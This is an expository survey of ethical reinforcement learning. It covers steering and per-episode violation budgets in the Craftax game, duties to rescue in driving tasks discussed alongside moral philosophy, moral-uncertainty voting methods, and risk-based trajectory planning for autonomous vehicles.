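Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of attacking a guard and a 10% chance of talking to him, and the classifier's probabilities are reversed. When α is 0.5, each action has a 50% chance. When α is 0, the agent plays as it learned to, and when α is 1, only the classifier's probabilities are used.

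The table gives points as a percentage of all available points, and violations on a scale where a player choosing actions at random scores 100. Each steered agent avoided only one kind of violation, so their row is an average over agents with different targets. The benchmark's creators trained the agent with an artificial conscience by penalising harmful actions.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
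| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Random player | 12.0 | 100.0 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that steering at 0.5 lowered the violation score by 62, but it also lost the agent 47% of its points. Most of the improvement came at low levels of steering. Going from no steering to 0.2 lowered the violation score by 56 and lost the agent 10.5 points, while going from 0.2 to 1 lowered the violation score by only another 11 and lost the agent another 7.3 points.

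The agent with the artificial conscience scores 8 more points than the one steered at 0.2, with slightly fewer violations. Playing half the games with the conscience agent and half with the agent steered at 1 would give an average of 19.8 points and a violation score of 100.2, which is 4 more points than steering at 0.5 for practically the same violations. The steered agents therefore show the trade-off curve for only one method, and it lies well below the best achievable curve. Training probably has an advantage here because it lets an agent learn a different route through the game, while steering only changes one choice at a time.

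Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the points-only agent *towards* violations, and the results cast doubt on how much of the improvement comes from ethical steering. At 0.2, the agent scored 19.3 points with a violation score of 107.8, almost the same as when steering it away from them. The violation score fell by more than 50 whichever way the agent was steered, so most of that fall can't be due to steering away from violations. More likely, mixing in other probabilities disrupted the agent's play, so that it committed violations at about the rate of a random player.

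With stronger steering, the direction does matter. At 0.8, agents steered away from deception had a deception score of 71, compared with 159 for agents steered towards it. Their total violation scores were much closer, at 96 and 110, so the method controls a chosen kind of violation quite well but has less effect on violations as a whole. It also depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the fairness classifier was right only 67% of the time.

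### Two agents with the same average

Each score in that table averages over repeated playthroughs, so it can't show whether violations were spread evenly or came in bursts. An agent that commits one violation in every episode has the same average as an agent that commits ten in every tenth episode and none in the rest. If their task returns are also equal, they sit at the same point on the trade-off curve, even though only the first agent stays within a limit of one violation per episode in every episode.

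A designer can tell them apart by changing the order of two steps in the calculation. Let $G$ be the pair of totals for one episode, task return and violations, and let $u$ be a *utility function*, which turns the pair into a single score. The designer can average the totals over episodes and then apply the utility, or apply the utility to each episode and then average:

$$u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

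Researchers call the first *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. Suppose both agents have a task return of 40 in every episode, and the utility equals the task return if there is at most one violation and zero if there are more. If the utility is applied after averaging, both agents score 40. If it is applied within each episode, the first agent scores 40, while the second scores 40 in nine episodes and zero in the tenth, for an average of 36.

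The order makes no difference if the utility is a weighted sum. With a penalty of 3 per violation, the first agent scores 37 in every episode. The second scores 40 nine times and 10 once, which also averages 37. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that this holds for linear scores in general. A fixed penalty per violation therefore cannot express a budget that applies to each episode.

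Applying the budget within each drive also reverses the ranking of policy C and the mixture of B and D. C scores 42. The mixture scores zero on the drives that leave two people behind and 40 on the others, so its average is 20.

An evaluator can report the difference with the *mean of the worst tenth*, which is the average number of violations in the 10% of episodes with the most violations. This is 1 for the first agent and 10 for the second. The share of episodes with any violation would be misleading here. It is 100% for the first agent and 10% for the second, so it would make the agent with the bursts look better.

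The right order depends on who receives the outcomes and how they add up. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use and speed, so it should average first. A patient goes through a treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the second order as naturally risk-aware because it counts each bad episode at its full severity. The same activity can call for either order. In the *Practical Guide*, a commuter may want to balance time and money over many journeys or on each one.

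Harm can also depend on what happens within a single step. Mertens and colleagues point out that the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a crash, so a penalty on total force would wrongly treat many gentle bumps as equal to one violent impact. Their main example is a company that schedules three workers on toxic tasks. A large dose in one day, a moderate dose over a month and a small dose over years can each do harm, and a schedule that guards against one may allow another. They argue that researchers need methods that handle all these timescales together, because existing methods make the designer choose between them.

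### Three dilemmas in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether the order of the two steps matters for trained agents. They used Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights. *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the game, took many of its mechanics from a predecessor that resembles a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. Singh and colleagues added three rules, each meant to forbid something that raises the score:

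- **No Killing.** The agent must not kill cows, bats or snails, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability.** The agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode. Every further unit is a violation.
- **Proportional Force.** The agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away. Killing a closer one counts as self-defence.

The comparison covers four ways of training. The first subtracts 10 points per violation and comes in three versions, which end the episode at the first violation, end it at the fourth, or let it continue. The second varies the ethical weight across five values from 0.1 to 10. The third is the Lagrangian method, which limits the average number of violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The fourth applies a utility within each episode.

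That utility is a smooth version of a budget. For an episode with game return $R$ and $v$ violations, it is

$$u = \sigma\bigl(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\bigr)\,R - v$$

where $k$ is the number of violations allowed and σ is a function that climbs steeply from 0 to 1. Take a budget of one and a return of 34. An episode without violations is worth 34, and one with a single violation is worth about 33. A second violation brings the value down to about −2, because σ falls almost to zero and the return no longer counts. For a strict version with no violations allowed, they raised the charge per violation from 1 to 10.

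An ordinary learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, but this utility scores a whole episode. Singh and colleagues therefore set the reward at each step to the change in utility since the previous step. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but here the final value remains, so the rewards add up to the episode's utility. The agent also receives its running totals as an extra input, because the right action depends on what has already happened. With a budget of one, for example, killing a cow for food may be worthwhile once, but killing a second is disastrous.

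The study comprises 183 training runs of a billion steps each. Every setting has three runs with different random seeds, the starting values that determine chance events in training. Singh and colleagues then tested all the agents in the same version of the game, without penalties or early endings, and counted every violation. Ending an episode at the first violation would have hidden any later ones. The game's own achievement records would also have understated the harm, since they register only the first kill of each species.

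### One curve for all four methods

Without a rule, the agent had an average return of about 37 and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of its episodes. Agents that almost never killed had returns of about 31 to 32, a loss of around 16%, whichever method was used. The table shows results for No Killing, and "Over one kill" is the share of episodes with two or more kills.

| Agent | Return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Over one kill | Mean kills, worst tenth |
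|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.1 | 7.3 | – | – |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian, limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Fixed penalty, episode continues | 31.8 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Per-episode budget of zero | 30.9 | 0.01 | – | – |

Preventing the last kills lowered return the most. Going from no rule to a budget of one kill removed about three quarters of the kills and lowered return by 2.9 points. Removing the remaining quarter lowered it by another 3.3, nearly four times as much per kill avoided. A designer who saw only the strict result would learn that preventing every kill reduces performance by 16%, but not that most kills can be prevented with a loss of 8%.

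When average return is plotted against average violations, the four methods lie on one shared curve, as Singh and colleagues expected. Both averages are sums over the states and actions the agent goes through, so some linear weighting can reach any point on the best curve, and a per-episode objective can't do better. The researchers add that any apparent advantage for the per-episode objective would probably have come from poor tuning of the other methods.

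They call the gap of 5 to 6 points the price of compliance in this environment, but it is more precisely the performance that these particular agents lost. Craftax has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, and according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) the best agent at that time averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. A much better agent might find it easier to live on plants, or might lose more by sparing animals. Because four methods agree, a tuning error in any one of them is less likely, but all four used the same network and learning algorithm.

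### The worst tenth of episodes

The study's main result is the mean number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes, which was 1.04, 1.14 and 2.20 for the three agents. These means depend almost entirely on the share of episodes with more than one kill. For the agent with a per-episode budget, the worst tenth is made up of the 0.4% of episodes with two kills and another 9.6% with one, so the mean is (0.4 × 2 + 9.6 × 1) / 10, or 1.04.

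Seen this way, the advantage over the Lagrangian method is small. In about 2,400 episodes each, the Lagrangian agent exceeded one kill about 31 times and the per-episode agent about 10 times. The difference is statistically significant, and cutting breaches by two thirds would matter if each one were grave. But the Lagrangian agent was limited only to an average of half a kill per episode, and it still made at most one kill in almost 99% of episodes.

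The Lagrangian agent's kills were also spread across episodes rather than concentrated in a few. The test lengths imply about 330 steps per episode, so the agent averaged roughly half a kill per episode. If kills occurred at random at that rate, about 9% of episodes would contain two or more, but only 1.3% did. Singh and colleagues find that the first kill brings most of the benefit, which probably explains why the agent rarely made a second.

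The comparison with the weighted sum shows a larger gap, but the agents are less evenly matched. The weighted agent killed almost twice as often on average as the other two, so its worst episodes would have been worse even if all three agents had spread their kills in the same way. Part of the difference between 2.20 and 1.04 therefore comes from the weighted agent's position on the trade-off curve. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted agent because it had the higher return, but on a shared curve a higher return comes with more violations.

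The per-episode budget and the Lagrangian method differed more on the Sustainability dilemma. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode budget and 3.73 with the Lagrangian method. More than one violation occurred in 10% of episodes with the budget and 55% with the Lagrangian method. The two figures for the per-episode budget are hard to reconcile, because if a tenth of episodes contain at least two violations, the worst tenth must average at least two. Both could be right if they are averages over three training runs that behaved very differently, and one run on this dilemma did collapse. The result is therefore a weak basis for a precise comparison.

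### Was it the objective or the extra input?

Unlike the other agents, the per-episode agent received its running totals as input. An agent whose input records an earlier killing might act with more restraint under any objective. To check this, Singh and colleagues gave the same input to agents trained on a weighted sum. If the totals were the cause, these control agents should also have had milder worst episodes.

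The extra input alone changed little. One control agent that had it earned a return of 32.5 and averaged 1.12 over the worst tenth of its episodes, while an ordinary weighted agent earned 32.9 and averaged 1.18. The per-episode agent had a better worst-tenth mean, 1.04, and a higher return, 34.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that the objective causes the difference. Their reasoning is sound, though a control agent with the same return as the per-episode agent would have tested this more directly.

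Raising the budget from one kill to two and then four raised the worst tenth from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10, but the return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2. An agent with a budget of four can behave exactly like one with a budget of one, so the best achievable score can't fall when the budget grows. The drop must come from imperfect training or chance. With only three runs per setting, differences of a point mean little.

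Discounting introduces a larger error. The changes in utility add up exactly only if later rewards are not discounted, but most of the runs used a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues estimate that this shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points, more than the 2.9 points apparently lost with the budget of one. Their two tables also give different figures for the share of the per-episode agent's episodes that contained a kill. Both figures are far above a tenth, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the worst-tenth mean, but neither is safe to rely on.

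### What a budget per episode is for

Over ten episodes, the steady agent and the agent that harms in bursts both harm ten creatures. If the victims are all different and each suffers the same harm, it's hard to see why it should matter to them how the harms are spread across episodes. Singh and colleagues argue that violations should never average out across episodes, because good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature harmed in another. But it doesn't restore a creature harmed earlier in the same episode either, and a budget of one violation per episode still permits a kill in every episode.

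A limit per episode makes more sense when harms build up, as toxic doses do, or when each episode serves a different user who was promised a certain standard. A car passenger can reasonably object to ten near misses on one journey even if the next nine passengers have none. Where neither condition holds, the average number of violations is the better target. Singh and colleagues themselves consider averages correct for things like power budgets, where a saving on one day makes up for an excess on another.

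A budget is also pointless if the agent has no reason to break the rule. In Proportional Force, the unrestricted agent killed a distant enemy only about once in 70,000 steps. The rule was crude, since it counted shooting back at a distant archer as unprovoked. But the dilemma exposed a weakness in another version of the method. In that version, instead of writing down the utility, Singh and colleagues fitted it to examples of better and worse episodes that they had labelled with their own rule. None of the examples for this dilemma had more than one violation. At high returns, the fitted utility ranked an episode with three violations above an episode with one, and the agent trained on it lost about 1.5 points without becoming any safer.

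## Avoiding harm and going to the rescue

All three Craftax rules were prohibitions, so an agent could obey them by not doing something. Picking up a stranded person is a duty to aid, which requires the agent to act in a particular place and usually within a limited time.

### Why helping usually takes more than not harming

Suppose a car and a wounded cat ahead of it are each equally likely to be in any lane of a five-lane road. Four times out of five, the cat is in another lane and the car can drive on. Otherwise a single lane change is enough, so the car averages 0.2 lane changes per cat. If the car has to reach an elderly person instead, it needs between zero and four lane changes, and 1.6 on average. Each lane change loses the car half a point, so it loses an average of 0.1 points per cat avoided and 0.8 per person rescued.

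*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz at Saarland University, describes the same difference in terms of single actions. A prohibition usually leaves the agent several permitted actions, and it can take whichever is best for its task. A rescue requires the agent's best effort, because helping sooner is better than helping later. Dargasz therefore gives the agent a separate rescue policy that picks exactly one action in each state, so the agent cannot choose actions for its task until the rescue is over.

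A duty to aid can also be harder to enforce. Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. If someone is stuck in the water but can't drown, an agent that hasn't helped yet may still do so later, so it never definitely breaks the rule. Dargasz points out that safety constraints alone can't enforce such a duty. The designer has to add a deadline or a reward for helping.

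Avoiding harm is usually easier than going to the rescue, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes someone whose light vehicle has lost its brakes and who must cling to a tree to keep it from hitting a pedestrian. Throwing a life preserver to a drowning swimmer takes much less effort.

### Who bears the cost of a rescue

A rescue can set back the agent's own task or endanger its passengers or people outside the car. A lane change on an empty road affects only the task. A higher risk of collision may do all three, since a crash can end the journey and injure both the passengers and another driver.

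Wu and Lin's car would lose 20 points for a collision whether it was empty and hit another empty car or hit a full school bus. For a given rescue bonus, it would therefore accept the same collision risk in both cases. A designer who wants the car to treat these cases differently needs to set a separate penalty for each.

The distinction matters because not everyone at risk has agreed to the risk. Passengers may have chosen a car that stops for people in trouble, but the driver in the next lane has not. Moral philosophers often ask how much a rescuer must give up. A car has no life or plans of its own, so any loss from a rescue falls on its owner, its passengers or somebody else on the road.

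### Three views of the duty to rescue

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. He based this on a principle about rescue. In its stronger version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weaker version applies only if the thing is very bad and we can prevent it without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death.

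A rescue that needs only a lane change is like saving the drowning child in Singer's pond example, and both versions of his principle require it. Singer also denies that such help is mere charity, so driving past is wrong. Ethical embedding divides ethical rewards into penalties for breaking norms and praise for good deeds, and it would naturally put a rescue under praise. On Singer's view, however, ignoring the person should be penalised as a breach of a norm.

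If the rescue endangers another driver, the weaker version no longer requires it, because a risk to someone's life is morally significant, but it doesn't forbid it either. The stronger version still requires the rescue unless the sacrifice is comparable to the harm prevented. If the person on the road will almost certainly die, and the rescue adds a 5% chance of a fatal crash, the sacrifice seems much smaller than the harm. But Singer also counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice. Whether the car must attempt the rescue then depends on whether it is wrong to expose a stranger to danger, which the principle doesn't settle.

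Small losses can also add up. Singer holds that neither distance nor the presence of other possible helpers reduces the obligation to help, and he accepts that acting on his principle would change our lives fundamentally. On a road with enough people in need, a car that followed his principle might never reach its destination. He does allow that it matters how much help others are expected to give, so a car needn't stop if the one ahead is already stopping. Several cars swerving towards the same person would add danger without saving anyone else.

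W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, based his ethics on several duties instead of one principle. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) lists seven: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. A *prima facie duty* always has some moral weight, but none of the seven always takes priority.

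In the lane-change case, the duty to do good competes at most with a promise to deliver the passenger on time, and a delay of a few seconds hardly breaks that promise. According to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), Ross never counts self-interest among the considerations to weigh. The car's lost reward therefore matters only if it represents something owed to somebody, and the half point for driving straight doesn't represent anything owed.

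When the rescue endangers another driver, the duty to do good conflicts with the duty not to injure. As McNaughton and Rawling explain, Ross denies that any algorithm can find the most stringent duty in a given situation. He thinks we can only consider the reasons for each course of action. This is awkward for a designer, because an ethical weight or a fixed ranking of duties is such an algorithm. Svegliato and colleagues' car follows Ross in having several duties, but it uses fixed penalties for neglecting them instead of relying on judgement.

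Many philosophers hold that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to aid. In Warren Quinn's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, it takes much more to override a person's right not to be harmed than to justify merely allowing a harm. James Rachels had argued against such a difference with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought the two equally bad. Quinn can agree, because his claim is about how much justification each act would need, and neither Smith nor Jones had any.

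On this view the lane-change rescue is still right, because it harms nobody, so nothing conflicts with the weaker duty to rescue. The dangerous rescue has to meet a higher standard. Suppose the person on the road has a 50% chance of dying without help and the car can certainly save them. If causing a death counts the same as allowing one, the car may raise the chance of killing another driver by up to 50 percentage points. If causing a death counts ten times as much, the limit is 5 points.

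Shelly Kagan's objection to Rachels also applies to that calculation. Kagan questions the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and asks why the factors should be added instead of, say, multiplied. A reward function that adds a bonus for helping to a penalty for harming has this assumption built in.

Cases about runaway trolleys test how far the priority of not harming extends. Many people think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. Frances Kamm puts five people on each track and argues that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. By the same reasoning, a car shouldn't swap one near-certain death for another. Judith Jarvis Thomson eventually concluded that we may not turn the trolley onto a stranger at all, since few of us would turn it onto ourselves. On that view, a car may not carry out a rescue that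 endangers another driver if its own passengers would refuse the same risk. Fitzpatrick replied that we can't be morally required to make such an extreme sacrifice, but we still have reason to reduce the total harm, so it must sometimes be permissible to impose a harm that we wouldn't accept ourselves.

### Delivering, not pushing and rescuing

Dargasz combined a prohibition and a duty to aid in one task. An agent on a 7 by 7 grid must carry a package across a narrow bridge from the northern shore of a river to the southern shore. One person walks over the bridge and falls in if the agent collides with them. Another walks along the southern shore and falls in at a dangerous spot. Anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out within a fixed time, which the agent can't observe.

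Dargasz's *reason-based agent* keeps its moral reasoning separate from its reward. It learns rules that connect facts to obligations, such as not to push someone who is on the bridge and to rescue someone who is in the water. When the agent breaks an obligation, a "moral judge" corrects it and names the reason it overlooked. In these experiments the judge was a program with handwritten rules, and it taught the agent to prioritise rescuing people over not pushing them. Three neural networks turn the obligations into behaviour. One delivers packages, one carries out rescues, and one estimates the risk of pushing someone so that a filter can block dangerous moves. When the agent has to rescue someone, the rescue network takes over, and the rescue takes priority over the filter if the two obligations conflict.

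The *multi-objective agent* used for comparison learned from a single reward, with an ethical weight calculated by ethical embedding. Each agent then completed 1,000 test episodes.

| | Reason-based | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |

Both agents rescued everyone who needed it, but the multi-objective agent carried out more rescues because people needed rescuing more often during its runs. It had learned where the person on the shore would fall in, so it went there and waited. The reason-based agent carried on with its delivery and had often finished before the fall. Waiting for an accident is ethically questionable, and an agent rewarded for rescuing people has no incentive to warn them.

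The duties may have reduced performance even though the number of deliveries was equal. An agent that waits beside the river will probably deliver later, and the number of deliveries doesn't reflect that delay. Measuring the loss would require comparing delivery times.

All 44 pushes happened when the reason-based agent's two obligations conflicted. They were unnecessary, because the agent could have waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the person in the water in time, as the multi-objective agent did. Dargasz defends the reason-based agent on the grounds that its judge didn't know how long a person could stay afloat. She regards the multi-objective agent's better result as overfitting, since it had learned the hidden drowning time of one small simulation.

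To test the ranking under uncertainty, Dargasz made drowning and pushing random and started every episode in the conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning per step and a 50% chance that a collision pushes someone into the water, the reason-based agent pushed in 456 people and rescued 761 in 1,000 episodes. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it pushed in 450 and rescued 413.

These figures don't support rushing. If waiting one step is enough to clear the bridge, it multiplies the chance of a successful rescue by 0.9 in the milder version and by 0.7 in the harsher one, which would mean roughly 76 and 124 fewer rescues respectively. In both versions, about 450 fewer people would be pushed into the water. Anyone who thinks duties not to harm are stronger than duties to rescue would wait. Most people who count all harms equally would too, unless those pushed in were nearly always saved. Dargasz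 argues that an agent shouldn't change its behaviour abruptly when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, as a reward maximiser might, but she accepts that an agent that can't take probabilities into account at all is limited.

Learning from reasons also did not prevent the agent from overfitting in its movements. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot in a version with two bridges, the reason-based agent kept heading for the old spot and rescued people in only 99 of the 396 episodes where someone needed help. The multi-objective agent did so in 61 of 791 such episodes. The reason-based agent's modular design made it easier to repair, because only the rescue network needed retraining, whereas the multi-objective agent needed a new ethical weight and full retraining.

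With the same modular design, a prohibition can greatly reduce performance. In another version, a person stands permanently on one of two bridges. Dargasz trained the delivery network without the filter, and it learned to take the blocked bridge because that route was shorter. When the filter was added after training, the agent repeatedly tried to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When the filter was active during training, the agent learned to use the other bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries. The rule required only a detour, so the rest of the loss came from adding the filter after training.

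Both agents put ethics strictly first, so they can lose more time than the person in need gains. In a version where the person in the water can't drown, the agent could deliver its package on the way to the person by taking a slightly longer route, but both agents took the shortest route. Dargasz suggests that the detour might well be morally permissible. Under Singer's stronger principle, that would depend on how bad a few more steps in the water are compared with a late package.

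### Why the ethical weight rose to 3.56

In the original bridge task, the smallest sufficient weight under ethical embedding was 0.53 when every episode began in the same state. It rose to 3.56 when the agent had to behave ethically from every state. Dargasz attributes the increase to a state in which the agent is next to its delivery point but has to turn back because people are drowning.

An example with invented distances shows why that state is so demanding. Let a delivery be worth 1 point and end the episode, let a rescue be worth $w$, and let γ be 0.9. An agent far from its goal can deliver after 8 steps, which is worth 0.43, or rescue someone after 8 steps and deliver after 10. The rescue delays the delivery by only two steps, so it is worthwhile if

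$$0.43\,w + 0.35 > 0.43$$

which holds for any weight above about 0.19. An agent next to its goal can have the full point at once. If the person is 10 steps away and the return takes another 10, turning back is worthwhile only if

$$0.35\,w + 0.12 > 1$$

and the weight must be above 2.5. The rescue is now far off, so discounting shrinks its reward, while the delivery the agent puts off is immediate. The rescue lowers the discounted task return by 0.08 in the first state and 0.88 in the second.

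Part of the increase arises because delivery ends the episode. A real delivery robot could hand over the package and then go straight to the river, but the simulated agent cannot rescue anyone after delivering, so only a large weight makes it delay delivery. In a related version, the multi-objective agent walked around its delivery point to avoid ending the episode too soon.

Dargasz trained the agent in the table with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum, so the guarantee of ethical behaviour didn't strictly apply. The agent's perfect rescue record suggests that the shortfall made no difference in the states it encountered. On a 9 by 9 grid with three bridges and four people, calculating the minimum exceeded a two-hour limit. The reason-based agent, by contrast, made every delivery on that grid and 568 rescues in the 577 episodes that called for one, but it pushed 40 people.

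### Agents that are unsure which moral theory is right

A designer who can't decide between Singer, Ross and Quinn could try to build the uncertainty into the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) assigns each moral theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and a score for every action and outcome. If the agent simply multiplied each theory's scores by its credence and added them up, a theory whose scores happened to be a thousand times larger would dominate, and there may be no common unit for converting one theory's scores into another's.

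They therefore look for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning agent represents each theory. Each has the same budget for voting for or against actions during an episode, and the votes count in proportion to credence. These agents learn to vote strategically against each other. In *variance voting*, the votes must reflect each theory's actual preferences, rescaled so that every theory's scores have the same average spread:

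$$\text{vote}_i(s,a) = C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence, $Q_i$ the theory's action value, $\mu_i$ its average over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ the typical spread of its values across the situations the agent meets. The agent chooses the action with the highest total.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small gridworlds based on the trolley problem. The agent can let a trolley hit a varying number of people or switch it onto a track where it hits one. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. Their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it favours doing nothing.

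With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always determined the action, however large X was. Each agent used all its votes on its preferred action, because it had no later decision to save them for. When an episode contained two trolleys and the second value of X was unknown, the agents saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another gridworld, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley onto a track with two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory scores these options −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological theory scores them −4, −1 and 0. Switching is a tolerable second choice under both theories, but apart from minor training artefacts, Nash voting only pushed the man or did nothing. Variance voting switched the trolley when the credences in the two theories were similar,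 and it took the stakes into account even with a single trolley.

Its weakness is that an option that neither theory would ever choose can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with scores of −300 and −10, which often changed the decision from switching to doing nothing. Suppose X is equally likely to be 2 or 10 and the choice is a single decision. Sacrificing one person to save ten then requires a utilitarian credence above about 42% without the doomsday action and above about 78% with it. The doomsday action widens the range of utilitarian scores far more than the range of deontological scores, so the utilitarian difference between one death and ten is small after rescaling.

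Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that any deterministic voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and always ignores irrelevant options must let one voter dictate the outcome. Variance voting respects unanimity. Nash voting was unaffected by the doomsday option, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that it can violate unanimity. They add that the difficulty depends on the theories being impossible to compare. If experts could agree on a common scale, adding up the weighted scores would be enough.

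The deontological theory in these experiments is much narrower than Ross's because it includes no duty to help. If a rescue needed only a lane change, this theory would rate helping and driving on equally, so any credence in the utilitarian theory, however small, would send the car to the person. If the rescue endangered another driver, the two theories would conflict much as they do in the trolley problem.

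The gridworlds contain no task besides the moral choice, so they can't show how much task performance an agent loses. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that their methods could also balance ordinary reward functions, so a designer might give the driving task its own vote. With variance voting, the doomsday problem would then arise almost constantly, because the car can nearly always steer into oncoming traffic. That option could change whether the car drives on or stops to help, even though the car would never take it.

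## Results from detailed traffic simulators

Wu and Lin's car chose between three actions on a road with only a few lanes, and learning to rescue people reduced its return only slightly. In real traffic, a car can lose time or crash in many more ways. At a junction, it has to predict what other drivers will do, and behind a cyclist it may have to choose between passing closely and driving slowly for the rest of the street. Several research groups have tested ethical driving in simulators that reproduce such situations, often from recordings of real roads.

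In the toy tasks, researchers measured ethical conduct by counting violations, such as running over a cat. Dangerous events are rare in recorded traffic, so researchers using detailed simulators instead estimate how much danger the car creates for each road user, whether or not any harm occurs.

### Risk as probability times severity

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01, and so does a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.1.

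To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will probably go and how uncertain that prediction is. For the harm, the researchers fitted curves to American crash records, one for people inside vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The main input is how abruptly the collision would change each party's velocity. For party A in a collision with party B, this is

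$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ stands for mass and $u$ for the speed of the two parties relative to each other, which depends on how fast each is moving and in which direction. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The same collision therefore creates a much higher risk for the pedestrian than for the passengers. The estimate deliberately ignores age, gender and damage to property.

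The car then needs a single score for each path it could take. Suppose a path gives the car a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05. Geisslinger and colleagues add up three quantities:

- the average risk, here 0.03;
- the average difference in risk between any two road users, here 0.04, which is meant to make the distribution fairer;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

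The simulations give all the principles equal weight, so the score can improve without anyone becoming safer. If the car raised its own risk to 0.05, the same as the cyclist's, the average risk would rise to 0.05 but the difference would fall to zero. The sum of the average and the difference would drop from 0.07 to 0.05, which would improve the score. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two road users, a designer can prevent it by giving the difference less than half the weight of the average.

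Equal weights don't give the three quantities equal influence either. If the worst possible harm is 0.5, the third quantity makes up 88% of the total. Geisslinger and colleagues allow for this by raising the harm to a power, which shrinks it. Even if the harm were cubed, the third quantity would still make up almost two thirds of the total.

### A planner that shares out risk without learning

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner doesn't learn from rewards. During a drive, it repeatedly generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each creates for every road user. If any paths are within a maximum acceptable risk, it chooses the one among them with the lowest combined cost for risk, discomfort and slow progress. Otherwise, it chooses by risk alone.

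In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, so the car stays behind them. The maximum can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The researchers compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and handwritten traffic scenes. The ethical version accounted for everyone's risk, the selfish version accounted for only the car's own, and the standard version accounted for no risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users.

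Everyone faced less risk with the ethical or selfish version than with the standard one. The two were similarly safe for the car itself, but the ethical version was safer for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the selfish version, it moved some risk from them to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car did, because a collision harms them more.

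The simulated accidents support this less clearly. The ethical and selfish versions led to about the same total harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The accidents still deserve attention, because the ethical planner was designed to lower the estimated risks, and a planner can do that without preventing much harm.

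These simulations are also limited because the other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore left out a further principle, responsibility, which gives less weight to risks faced by people who create danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

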